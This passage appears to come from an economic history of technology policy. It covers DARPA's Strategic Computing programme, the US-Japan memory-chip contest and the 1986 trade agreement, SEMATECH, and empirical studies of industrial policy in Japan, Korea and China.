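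Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection." Its managers produced good components but could not fit them together, because several did not exist when the plan was drawn up. McCarthy had warned for much the same reason against copying the moon programme. The third NavLab supports this verdict, since its computer was an ordinary commercial laptop to which the programme had contributed nothing. Salisbury argues more harshly that the advances look small beside the money spent and the promises made.

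Defenders of the programme's military value point mainly to DART, a planning tool that DARPA added near the end. To move an army overseas, planners must work out which ships and aircraft are available, how to load them and which routes to use. This took days or weeks by hand, and DART cut it to hours. The US Army used it in 1990 to plan the move of an entire corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War was worth everything the programme had spent on AI. They give no calculation, and the claim would be hard to check because nobody knows how much slower the move would have been without DART. But DART was clearly useful, and like the Navy's planner, it did a well-understood job for people who wanted it done.

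Issues in Science and Technology objects to calling the programme a failure, because there are few ways to measure a programme with so many aims. The journal found that the programme had produced few civilian products by 2003 but expected more, since new technology often takes decades to mature.

Work on driverless vehicles supports this. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small neural network to steer, using about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, and it performed about as well as the university's hand-written software. In 1995 a later NavLab drove from Washington to San Diego and steered itself for 98 per cent of the way, with a program that combined ideas from the neural network with a simple model of the road. DARPA returned to driverless vehicles through open contests. In 2004 no entrant completed more than about 12 kilometres of a desert course over 200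 kilometres long. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, with Stanford's first and two from Carnegie Mellon next, and in 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a contest in a mock town. Google hired leading members of both teams for the driverless-car project it began in 2009. The contests succeeded where the earlier demonstrations had not, because anyone could enter and DARPA paid only for results.

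Speech technology reached products by a similar route. James and Janet Baker's dictation company, Dragon, worked in DARPA's speech programme in the late 1980s. DARPA kept funding speech recognition and translation through the 1990s and 2000s, with common tests for the competing groups. From 2003 it also paid for a large project, led by SRI, to build a software assistant that could learn. Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, came out of that project.

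It is uncertain how much of this was due to Strategic Computing. The programme paid for NavLab and several years of speech research, and without that money the Carnegie Mellon group might have broken up. But the later successes also needed much faster computers, which the commercial market supplied, and methods that learn from examples, which were not an important part of the 1983 plan.

### What the two waves of funding had in common

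DARPA's first wave of AI funding had almost no checkable goals, while the second had precise goals with dates. Funding fell within about a dozen years both times. In the first wave, vague goals made it hard for researchers to defend their work when Heilmeier questioned it. In the second, the precise goals let Schwartz list what the programme had failed to achieve, and they encouraged Martin Marietta to focus on the next demonstration.

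As in the 1970s, events outside the field determined when the cuts came, this time the deficit and the exemption of missile defence. Both times, new directors chose what to cut, and they mostly spared work that had a satisfied user, such as networking and naval planning, or a test that everyone accepted. Speech recognition had no agreed tests in 1976, but it gained money under Schwartz once it had them.

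In both waves, researchers promised general abilities but delivered narrow ones. The general methods that eventually worked came from small projects at the edge of the main effort, such as Baker's use of probabilities to recognise speech and Pomerleau's neural network for steering a vehicle. Each took about twenty years to reach a large market, longer than any of the officials who funded them stayed in office.

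## Did policy decide who won the memory-chip market?

In 1978 American firms sold about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM memory chips. By 1986 they sold 20 per cent and Japanese firms 75 per cent, as Irwin reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). Every chip firm knew what a good memory chip was, whereas nobody knew how to build the reasoning machines that ICOT and DARPA wanted. Buyers could swap one maker's DRAM for another's, so they chose on price and reliability. The American government responded to the loss with a trade agreement, tariffs and a research consortium. By 1993 American firms again sold more chips overall than Japanese firms, but they never won back the DRAM market, which Korean firms took from the Japanese during the 1990s.

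### Why costs fall with output

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a thin disc of silicon and throws away the copies that do not work. The share that works is the yield. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90 per cent of its output may be faulty. With enough experience, engineers can trace the faults and adjust the process to bring that share below 10 per cent. In 1982 yield problems accounted for about 80 per cent of the cost of a 64K DRAM, a memory chip that stored about 64,000 bits.

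People in the industry used to say that the cost of a chip fell by 28 per cent each time total output doubled. That figure came from average prices between 1964 and 1975, with no allowance for anything else that changed in those years. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, had much better data, with quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 for all the firms that sold DRAM on the open market. Over seven generations of chip, they found that costs fell by about 20 per cent per doubling. If a firm has made Q chips of one type, its unit cost is then

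cost(Q) = cost(1) × Q^(−0.32)

because 2 to the power −0.32 is 0.8. A firm with eight times its rival's output is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of the rival's.

Irwin and Klenow also found that firms learn from each other, which weakens the case for a subsidy. A firm learned about a third as much from one more chip made by another firm as from one more chip of its own. Without this shared learning, a government could pay its own firms to produce more, their costs would fall, and foreign firms might never catch up. The table shows how shared learning changes the example when the two firms are the only ones in the market.

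| | Chips made | Experience, own output only | Experience, counting a third of the rival's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 8 million | 8 million | 8.3 million |
| Follower | 1 million | 1 million | 3.7 million |
| Leader's cost as a share of the follower's | | 51 per cent | 77 per cent |

If other firms have made another 24 million chips, both firms learn from those too, and the leader's cost advantage shrinks to about 10 per cent.

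Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, so a national subsidy pays partly for other countries' learning. Each extra chip a firm makes gives every rival a third as much experience as it gives the firm itself. If a subsidised firm has six foreign rivals, together they gain twice as much experience as it does. The firm still improves its position against each rival, but by less than if they learned nothing from its output.

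Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped noticeably with the next in only two of the seven generations. Seven firms that had not made earlier chips entered the market for 64K chips, while five established firms left. Since each generation lasted three to five years, a lead that a government had paid for might not last much longer than that.

The evidence is mixed. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. He too found that it mattered little whether a firm's rivals were domestic or foreign, but in EPROMs experience carried over widely from one generation to the next, which would make an early lead more valuable. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds a smaller learning effect in DRAM once the analysis allows for firms that make several products.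 *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes falling costs to deliberate work on yields, so a firm that merely produces more may not learn much.

How the knowledge crosses borders also matters. Some of it may travel through joint ventures or with engineers who change jobs, but Irwin and Klenow could not tell these routes apart. Goldberg and Juhász, who also find large spillovers between countries, point out that firms can stop sharing knowledge or shut some countries out. Governments that subsidise chip factories today, as the United States does under the CHIPS Act of 2022, therefore can't assume that the spillovers of the 1980s will continue.

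### What the VLSI Project did

In the mid-1970s Japan was opening its computer market to foreign firms, and its government feared for the survival of the domestic industry. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes the VLSI Project as the government's response. The project aimed to improve the production of chips for large computers, and Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part from 1976 to 1980. Its budget was about 70 billion yen, or roughly $300 million at the time. The government lent the firms about 40 per cent of this, which they had to repay only if they profited from the results.

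About 100 researchers worked in a joint laboratory in Kawasaki on problems that all five firms shared, such as how to draw finer lines on silicon and how to grow better crystals. The firms did most of the work in their own laboratories and kept competing over the chips themselves. The project produced around 1,000 patent applications. It also helped two camera makers, Nikon and Canon, develop machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, a market that American firms had dominated until then.

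The state-owned telephone company, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), ran its own chip projects at the same time. It gave its suppliers designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips at little cost. Ham and colleagues note that observers later credited both sets of projects with helping Japan to catch up, and nobody has separated their effects. Unlike ICOT's members, the chip firms were already selling the product that the research was meant to improve, so they could immediately use what they learned.

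The timing partly fits the view that the projects mattered. Japanese firms introduced the 64K chip in 1978, earlier than the Americans expected, and held about two-thirds of the market for it from 1979 to 1986. But they had already gained ground in the previous generation of chips, while the VLSI Project was still under way.

Irwin and Klenow's data count against a large effect from shared research. If it had given Japanese firms a head start, their costs should have started lower in each chip generation or fallen faster, and Irwin and Klenow found neither. However, they inferred costs from prices and shipments, so they may have missed differences that would be obvious inside the factories.

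### Why Japan might have won anyway

Irwin attributes the growth of Japan's chip industry mainly to its customers. Consumer electronics accounted for 47 per cent of chip demand in Japan in 1984 and 8 per cent in the United States. The same large Japanese companies made both chips and televisions, so their chip divisions had steady orders from the parent firm. Most American producers were smaller firms that depended on chip sales. DRAM also suited newcomers with good factories, because the design was fairly simple and success depended on quality control at high volume.

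American firms were weakest in quality control. In the National Research Council's symposium record *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described how American managers saw the gap in the 1980s. They had argued with customers about whether one chip in 100 could be faulty, or only four in 1,000, and no customer asked for better until Japanese firms supplied it. When the managers compared factories, they found that 80 to 90 per cent of wafers came through American production lines undamaged, compared with 98 per cent in Japan. With the same equipment, Japanese factories also processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time.

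Moore's figures are hard to reconcile with Irwin and Klenow's finding that Japanese firms learned no faster. Moore compared factories in general, at a time when most American firms had left the DRAM market. Irwin and Klenow compared DRAM makers with one another, and the American firms that stayed were probably the better ones. But they got nearly the same results when they looked only at firms that produced continuously, so the disagreement remains.

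Cheap capital is the other common explanation. *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011) describes groups of Japanese companies built around a bank that lent to its members and shared directors with them, which arguably lowered their borrowing costs. A new chip factory cost about $100 million in the mid-1980s, and its owner had only a few years to earn the money back, so a firm with a patient lender could keep building through a slump.

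The amount of state money does little to explain who won. In 1986 the American government spent about ten times as much on chip research as the Japanese government did, although mostly for military purposes. The VLSI Project, which lasted four years and had 100 joint researchers, also could not plausibly have caused two- or threefold differences in factory output. The project and NTT probably brought forward a Japanese success that good factories and strong home demand were already making likely.

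### Price floors and a secret letter

In June 1985, during a slump, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, asked the government to act against barriers to American chips in Japan. Later that month Micron, a small DRAM maker in Idaho, accused Japanese firms of dumping, which in American law means selling abroad for less than the price at home, or for less than cost plus a set profit. In December the Commerce Department opened its own dumping case without waiting for a company to complain.

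The Commerce Department's preliminary findings put the dumping margins as high as 108 per cent for newer DRAMs and 188 per cent for EPROMs. These margins did not mean that Japanese firms were losing money. In the 64K case, the only Japanese firm with verifiable profit figures had earned more than the legal minimum of 8 per cent. Officials assumed that the other firms should have earned the same profit, which raised the price they considered fair.

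The learning curve also gives firms a legitimate reason to sell below cost for a time. Early output is expensive, but firms learn to produce more cheaply by making it, so they may accept losses at first and recover them later. American firms had the same reason.

Japan faced automatic duties if the cases ran their course, and settled just before the deadline at the end of July 1986. The agreement had three main parts:

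- **Price floors.** Each quarter the Commerce Department would calculate, from every Japanese firm's reported costs, the lowest price at which it could sell in the United States.
- **Monitoring of exports.** The Japanese government would watch the costs and prices of chips sold to other countries. The text did not say what it had to do if the prices were too low.
- **Market share.** A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. The Japanese government wrote that it considered this possible. The foreign share at the time was about 8.5 per cent.

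Irwin worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, and economists there doubted the case for the agreement, so he writes as a critic. The details support much of the criticism. The Commerce Department based its first price floors on old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheap in Asia, and traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States. About 25,000 chips fitted in a car boot, so a price difference of $2 a chip was worth some $50,000 a trip.

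MITI had no legal power to set Japanese firms' export prices. It could only press them to produce less, and in February 1987 it asked them to cut output by 10 per cent. The American trade association complained that MITI was creating artificial shortages, although an industry can hardly raise its prices everywhere without selling less. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce official who had proposed the US government's own dumping case, later called it "the supreme irony" that American free-traders were asking Japan to form a cartel.

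The White House lost patience within months. The Central Intelligence Agency lured a Japanese firm's agents into selling below the floor price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in the Japanese market. The tariffs partly worked. Japanese firms began to follow MITI's instructions, and by November Washington had lifted the tariffs imposed over dumping.

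### Who paid and who gained

The 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan raised prices for chip buyers. A 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although chip prices normally fall. A boom in computer sales caused part of the rise. Irwin and Klenow estimated that the agreement restricted Japanese output of 64K and 256K chips about as much as a 25 per cent increase in production costs would have.

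Japanese producers were among the main winners. They sold fewer chips but at much higher prices, and by one analyst's estimate they made $1.2 billion on the newest DRAM in 1988 alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concluded that the price floor did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry, because it did not account for the learning curve. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their American competitors.

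Only two American firms still made DRAM for sale on the open market. Texas Instruments earned as much as 60 per cent of its 1988 profits from DRAM, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. None of the firms that had left the market came back. In 1989 seven companies, including IBM, tried to set up a joint DRAM maker called U.S. Memories. The plan collapsed in January 1990 because other large buyers, including Apple, would not promise to buy its chips.

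Irwin cites a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that the agreement cost American buyers about $1.2 billion, while American producers gained $260 million and foreign producers gained $835 million. The agreement added about 2,300 jobs in the American chip industry, at more than $500,000 in higher prices for each job. Another rough estimate is that computer makers lost one job for every DRAM job saved. Neither estimate is precise, but even if they were off by a factor of two, the price floors would not have been a good bargain for the United States as a whole.

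American computer makers organised in 1989 to oppose the price floors, and the two governments dropped them when they renewed the agreement in 1991. They kept the market-share target and moved it from the secret letter into the agreement itself. Foreign firms reached 20.2 per cent of the Japanese market in the last quarter of 1992, helped by a weak Japanese economy and by MITI's pressure on large buyers.

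The higher prices also helped Korean firms. The agreement did not cover them, so Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai could sell at the higher world price without a price floor or a production limit. Irwin concludes that this accelerated their entry. It probably affected when they became strong competitors more than whether they did, since they had rich parent companies and were willing to invest through slumps. Samsung had also started making DRAM before the agreement, using a 64K design it licensed from the American firm Micron in 1983.

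In 1992 Micron accused Korean chipmakers of dumping too. The Commerce Department first put Samsung's dumping margin at 87 per cent, relying on Micron's figures, and cut it to 0.74 per cent once Samsung supplied its own. By 1995 Samsung was selling $8.2 billion worth of chips a year, more than Texas Instruments.

### SEMATECH changes its mission

The government also responded by paying for research. In 1987 a Defense Department advisory board warned that the armed forces could come to depend on Japanese chips. That August, 14 American companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set up SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, in Texas. DARPA contributed up to $100 million a year, just under half of SEMATECH's budget. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. By the time federal funding ended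 in 1996, the government had paid about $850 million.

SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it admitted only American-owned firms. Its members lent it more than half of its 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years. Members disagreed about what they were paying for, as they had at MCC, the earlier American consortium. Some expected the next generation of technology, and others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH planned to run two production lines, using memory designs from IBM and AT&T, so that all members could learn from them. But members could learn little without full-scale production, and they did not want to show competitors the manufacturing methods that gave them an advantage. The consortium had no full-time head until DARPA threatened to withhold funding.

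In 1989 SEMATECH turned its attention to its members' equipment and materials suppliers. The members all bought machines from these suppliers and wanted better ones, so projects to improve the machines didn't reveal any member's secrets. Many of the suppliers were small firms with a single product, and they were losing the market to Japanese competitors. SEMATECH paid them to develop machines, tested the results and taught them quality control. It spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on supplier projects in 1991, up from less than $30 million in 1989.

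SEMATECH also chose short projects, which avoided MCC's problem of impatient members. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 per cent of its research money went to work expected to give usable results within one to three years. Even so, three members, including Micron, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had shifted from developing advanced processes to giving money to equipment makers.

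### Did SEMATECH work?

Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), judged in *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) that the consortium had shown how such an alliance could improve an industry's technology and use public money properly. GAO credited the senior executives who oversaw SEMATECH and found that equipment suppliers had gained most. It also thought SEMATECH should have studied the suppliers' decline before drawing up its first plan, and doubted whether others could repeat its success.

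Economists asked the narrower question of whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) explained that a consortium might raise its members' research spending by committing them to work that competitors can copy, which firms tend to neglect. Or it might lower their spending by letting them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow compared the members with other American chip firms from 1970 to 1993. They found that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales, or some $300 million a year for the members they could study.

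On this reading, SEMATECH saved its members money by ending duplicate work. Irwin and Klenow argued that firms have every reason to arrange such savings themselves, so the savings do not justify a subsidy. They were less sure of SEMATECH's other effects. Members' profits rose faster than those of other firms, but they could not tell from the data whether members' productivity did too.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reanalysed the same data and found serious mistakes. The published tables had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01, which is effectively zero. A fall of about 1.5 points remained only when large firms were given more weight. Of the 71 companies in the sample, 12 were not chipmakers, and only six were SEMATECH members.

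Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data. Their estimates still suggest that members cut their research spending somewhat, but most are too imprecise to rely on. They also disputed what a cut would mean. For example, two firms may each need the results of the same three preliminary projects before they can start on their own products. If they split the cost, products that neither could have afforded alone may become worthwhile, and research spending could go up. Sharing can also justify a subsidy, for example when buyers gain much more from an invention than the inventor can charge them.

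Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that members kept paying, and paid more than before, after the public money stopped. This shows that the remaining members thought SEMATECH was worth its price, and it is stronger evidence than their praise. It doesn't show that the government needed to pay in the first place. Clark McFadden, a lawyer at the firm that represented the trade association, told the National Research Council's symposium that SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, because federal involvement made companies feel they could not risk staying out. He had an interest in saying so, but MCC's early loss of members makes his claim believable. The subsidy may have been needed only to start SEMATECH.

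The government itself got no tangible technical return for its money. Benzmiller, who interviewed several of the people involved, found that DARPA repeatedly asked for research on custom chips for military systems and on advanced methods of printing circuits, but SEMATECH's members set the agenda. Judged by military use, SEMATECH did worse than the Navy's planning software.

### What explains the American recovery?

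The largest cause was probably the change in what American firms sold. Heavy losses to Japanese competition pushed Intel to give up DRAM in the mid-1980s and concentrate on microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. No government had planned this move, which took Intel into a better business. Design mattered more in microprocessors than in memory, and customers who had written software for one kind of processor could not easily switch to another. In 1995 Intel sold $13.6 billion worth of chips, more than four times its total revenue in 1989 and over a fifth of all American chip sales.

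Korea's entry explains much of Japan's decline, because Korean firms broke Japanese firms' hold on DRAM. This helped American firms pass Japanese firms in total sales, but it explains little of America's rise because it didn't increase sales of American chips. The dollar also lost almost half its value against the yen between 1985 and 1988, which made American chips cheaper abroad. But Japan's market share kept growing for several years, so the exchange rate alone can't have been decisive.

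The market-share target had the clearest effect on sales. Japan bought roughly a third of the world's chips in 1992, and the foreign share there had risen by almost 12 percentage points, so the gain equalled at most four points of the world market. American firms retook the lead the next year by a margin narrow enough for four points to matter. Some of the gain would have come anyway as Japanese computer makers bought American processors, but Irwin cites figures suggesting that such changes in demand do not explain most of it.

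SEMATECH's contribution is harder to see in the sales figures. Any effect was most likely on American equipment makers, which regained market share soon after SEMATECH began to support them. Moore told the symposium that Intel now paid more tax every quarter than the government had ever spent on SEMATECH, but most of Intel's profits came from processors, which SEMATECH did not design. Irwin and Klenow thought that the dollar, the trade agreement and the shift from memory to processors might account for most of the recovery, and Flamm and Wang's corrections do not weaken that judgement.

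The price floors did nothing for the wider recovery, but they may have helped Micron survive to become the only large American maker of DRAM today. In 1986 it was a small firm with only one product to sell in a slump, and the high prices of 1988 paid for much of its growth. It might have survived without them, as it survived later slumps, and nobody has estimated the odds. Micron bought Texas Instruments' memory business in 1998 and later took over Japan's remaining DRAM businesses, which had merged and then failed in 2012.

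## When does industrial policy work, according to measured studies?

One industry's record cannot show whether state support usually works. Japan's chip makers had support and won the DRAM market, but they might have won without it. Economists therefore compare many industries, firms or research consortia at once, and their results differ by country. Korea's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s seems to have worked. Japan's support went disproportionately to slow-growing sectors, and China's subsidies raised its share of world shipbuilding at a very high cost.

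### Why success stories prove little

Officials do not choose industries at random. If they back an industry that was about to grow anyway, it grows and the policy appears to have worked. If they rescue one that is dying, it goes on shrinking and the policy looks useless, even if it saved half the firms. Economists call this the selection problem. It can make support look more or less effective than it was, and researchers often cannot tell which.

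Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) report in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that every successful latecomer to chip making they know of used aggressive industrial policy early on. By itself, this is weak evidence that such policy works, because it leaves out any country that spent heavily and failed.

The most common remedy is to compare changes in supported and unsupported industries. Suppose output rises from 100 to 300 over ten years in supported industries and from 100 to 150 in unsupported ones. If the supported industries would also have reached 150 without the policy, the policy doubled their output rather than tripling it. The estimate depends on that assumption, which researchers test by checking whether output in the two groups grew at similar rates before the policy began.

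Other researchers look for accidents that had the effect of a policy. Réka Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of Britain, which protected some French regions from British cotton yarn more than others. The better-protected regions took up mechanised spinning and kept it after the wars. Nobody had picked those regions for their promise, so selection bias is not a concern. But the case for industrial policy depends on officials choosing well, which this kind of study cannot test.

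*The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a 2024 review by Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, argues that most older studies only correlated support with growth, and that newer studies, which better account for how governments choose which industries to support, are generally more favourable. Juhász and Lane wrote some of the newer studies, but the Japanese evidence shows that their criticism of the older ones is fair.

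### Which Japanese industries got the money?

MITI had a reputation abroad for picking winners. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993; final version 1996) tested that reputation across the economy. It measured how far each sector's cheap state loans, direct subsidies, tariffs and tax relief differed from the average. Only the difference matters, because capital and workers move towards a sector when it does better than the others, so a tax break given equally to every sector favours none of them.

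*Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955–1990)* found that a disproportionate share of state support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors where doubling the inputs less than doubles the output. Chip making, by contrast, grows fast, and doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. The paper also found no evidence that support raised productivity, meaning how much a sector produces from given amounts of labour and capital. *Japanese industrial policy is not a good model for America*, an opinion piece in The Hill by the paper's co-author Richard Beason, mentions one exception, a small effect of state loans in mining, which was declining and mattered little to the economy.

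This is good evidence against the idea that Japan's money mostly backed future winners. It is much weaker evidence on whether the money helped the sectors that received it, since officials may have chosen them because they were struggling. The sectors are also very broad. "Electrical machinery" covers washing machines as well as computers, so a well-run project for chip makers would hardly show in the sector's results.

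Coarse data can change a study's result. Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, repeated the exercise for the 1990s while a student at Columbia University and found no robust link between support and growth. But the Japanese tax figures combined four kinds of machinery, from cars to precision instruments. When he excluded mining, tax relief had a statistically strong link to faster productivity growth. The link disappeared only when he also excluded all the machinery sectors. He did so because most of the relief may have gone to struggling makers of general machinery, but this also removed the two sectors with the fastest productivity growth.

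Other formal studies of Japan agree with Beason and Weinstein. *Industrial Policy, Innovation Policy, and Japanese Competitiveness* reports that these studies uniformly find little or no gain from industrial policy, and that most of the resources went to large, politically influential "backward" sectors.

Foreign competition seems to have done more to raise Japanese productivity. Robert Lawrence and David Weinstein compared Japanese sectors in a 1999 paper, quoted in the National Foundation for American Policy's *Industrial Policy and U.S. Innovation* (2021). In electrical machinery, the share of imports that competed with Japanese products rose from 68 per cent in 1970 to 99 per cent in 1985, which they estimate raised the sector's productivity by about 35 per cent. Imports that did not compete with anything made in Japan had almost no effect, so the gain probably came from the pressure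 on Japanese firms. Early protection was associated with slower productivity growth. The foundation campaigns against industrial policy and chose quotations that support its position, but the comparison between the two kinds of import is hard to dismiss.

### Which research consortia raised patenting?

Studies have found better results from Japan's research consortia than from its subsidies. For *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara collected nearly every company consortium that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, and had usable data on about 145. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes. The researchers then counted each member's patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and did the same for similar firms outside the consortium.

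Consortium members did much better than other firms in a simple comparison, but firms that join consortia tend to be good at research already. Allowing for fixed differences between firms reduced the gain to about 5 per cent, measured in American patents. The study used American patents to filter for quality, because a Japanese firm had to translate and rewrite an application for the United States and usually did so only for its better ideas.

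Consortium members' lead tended to fade between the fourth and eighth years, when about half the consortia were closing, and then grew again. For many consortia, the government had assigned patents from the joint research to the consortium, so a firm with a useful discovery had a reason to keep it secret until the project ended.

The study's comparison of different consortia is its more useful part. Economic theory predicts that firms gain from joint research when they can learn from each other, and gain less when they sell the same products, because the benefit of their own lower costs is then offset by their rivals' lower costs. Branstetter and Sakakibara used patents to score how similar two firms' technology was. If one firm has 30 patents in optics and 40 in materials, and the other has 40 and 30, they score 0.96. Two firms with no field in common score 0. The study estimates that if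 one consortium scored 0.2 higher than another, the rise in its members' American patents would be about 14 per cent larger.

Partners that often competed with each other did somewhat worse, but this result appeared with some methods and not others. Basic research gave clearly better results than applied research, though this finding rests on managers' own ratings of a smaller set of projects. Budget size made little difference. The researchers conclude that design matters more than money, but they admit that their budget figures may be too rough to show an effect. They had to assume that members shared the costs equally, and they could not see the parallel research that firms ran privately when a technology looked profitable.

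Patents measure knowledge better than they measure sales. ICOT, which did basic research, could score well on a test based on patents even though it produced nothing its members wanted to sell. SEMATECH's move from shared production to equipment, where its rival members had no secrets to protect, fits the findings. SEMATECH's members probably cut their own research a little, whereas *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that firms that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more from it.

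### Korea's heavy-industry drive

The strongest evidence in favour of targeting particular industries comes from South Korea. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to do more of their own fighting. South Korea had no arms industry and feared an invasion from the North. In January 1973 its military-backed president, Park Chung-hee, launched a drive to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, all of which an arms industry would need.

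*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) describes the tools the government used. State-directed loans made up half of all domestic credit and had interest rates about 5 percentage points lower than ordinary loans. Favoured industries could choose a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit on machinery or faster write-offs, and they could import equipment and materials with little or no duty. The government did not much increase these industries' protection from imports.

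The drive ended suddenly when Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979. His successors withdrew the special loans and evened out the taxes. The drive is unusually useful for research because a foreign crisis started it and an assassination ended it, so neither date depended on how the industries were doing.

Lane compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. Output in the targeted industries grew by more than 100 per cent relative to the others, and output per worker by more than 15 per cent. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to become export specialities, meaning that Korea's share of world trade in the product was larger than its share of world trade overall. Most of the export gain came after 1979. Industries that bought the new steel and chemicals also grew faster, while industries that supplied the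 targeted ones gained little. Lane found no sign that the policy took investment away from other industries.

Korea may have picked industries that were bound to grow anyway. Its planners had closely followed Japan's economic plan for 1958 to 1968, so they knew which industries had taken off in a country much like theirs. Foreign lenders were more doubtful, and in 1969 the World Bank helped to block an early steel mill, concluding that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". To account for the possibility that Korea had picked likely winners, Lane also compared the Korean industries with the same industries abroad, and the main results held.

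He does not count what the drive cost, or ask whether the economy as a whole would have done better if the money had been spent elsewhere. Even with a gain of this size in the chosen industries, the economy could have lost overall. He also thinks such a policy needs capable officials and politicians with the right incentives. Park's government could ignore lobbyists, which few elected governments can do.

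### What do chip subsidies buy?

Governments often hide subsidies in cheap loans, land and share purchases, so researchers have to estimate them. For chips, one of the two methods Goldberg and colleagues used was to collect 58 policies announced from 2010 to 2022. For every $1,000 of a year's national income, Korea had committed about $51 and China about $42, so China's commitments were very large in total but not unusual for the size of its economy.

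Their other method infers subsidies from prices. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about what they paid factories between 2004 and 2019, and estimated the factory's cost from each price. After allowing for wages, quality, the type of chip and the factory's experience, they treated any remaining cost advantage as a subsidy. Relative to Taiwan, the estimated subsidy was 6.8 per cent for Japan, 6.6 for Korea, 6.3 for China and 4.3 for the United States.

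Those figures need care because good management or cheap electricity would also look like a subsidy under this method. The method measures subsidies relative to Taiwan, which the OECD counts among the industry's major supporters, so Taiwan's own support would make everyone else's look smaller. It also leaves out memory chips and research grants. Under both methods, China is not an outlier, which makes that result more believable than either method would alone.

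Other countries share in the learning that a subsidy pays for, as they did with DRAMs in the 1980s. A factory learns about seven times as much from making a wafer itself as from a foreign rival making one, but foreign rivals together often make more than seven times as many wafers. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet calculated whether any country's subsidies were worth the cost.

### Ships, listed firms and misallocation in China

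Panle Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur used similar reasoning for Chinese shipbuilding, which Beijing made a priority in the mid-2000s. They estimated the subsidies from an otherwise unexplained drop in Chinese shipyards' costs, then modelled how the world industry would have developed without them. Their 2019 paper, *China's Industrial Policy*, finds that the policy raised China's share of the world market by more than 40 per cent, mostly by taking orders from other countries' yards. The subsidies cost several times what the Chinese yards gained in profit.

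Subsidies for existing yards to produce and invest could make sense for a government that wanted market share for its own sake, but subsidies for opening new yards were wasteful because they drew in many inefficient yards that soon stood idle. The government would have done much less damage if it had paid subsidies during slumps, when building is cheap, and favoured the most productive yards. These findings depend on the model describing the industry well, and they leave out any naval value of a large shipbuilding industry.

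In *Picking Winners?*, Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018. Direct subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, and firms that received them had slower productivity growth afterwards. That held even for subsidies meant for research or new equipment. Subsidies did raise employment, which may have been what local officials wanted. Selection could explain part of the slow growth, but it would not change the finding about which firms got the money. In 2015, however, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies were associated with faster productivity growth in sectors with strong competition, using data on medium-sized and large Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007.

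*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4 per cent of national income a year and lowered the productivity of the whole economy by about 1.2 per cent. The loss comes from misallocation. If a worker who would produce 100 yuan of goods in an unsupported firm moves to a subsidised one and produces 90, the country is 10 yuan poorer, although the subsidised firm has grown. Such calculations are poor at capturing benefits that take many years to arrive, as most of Korea's export gains did.

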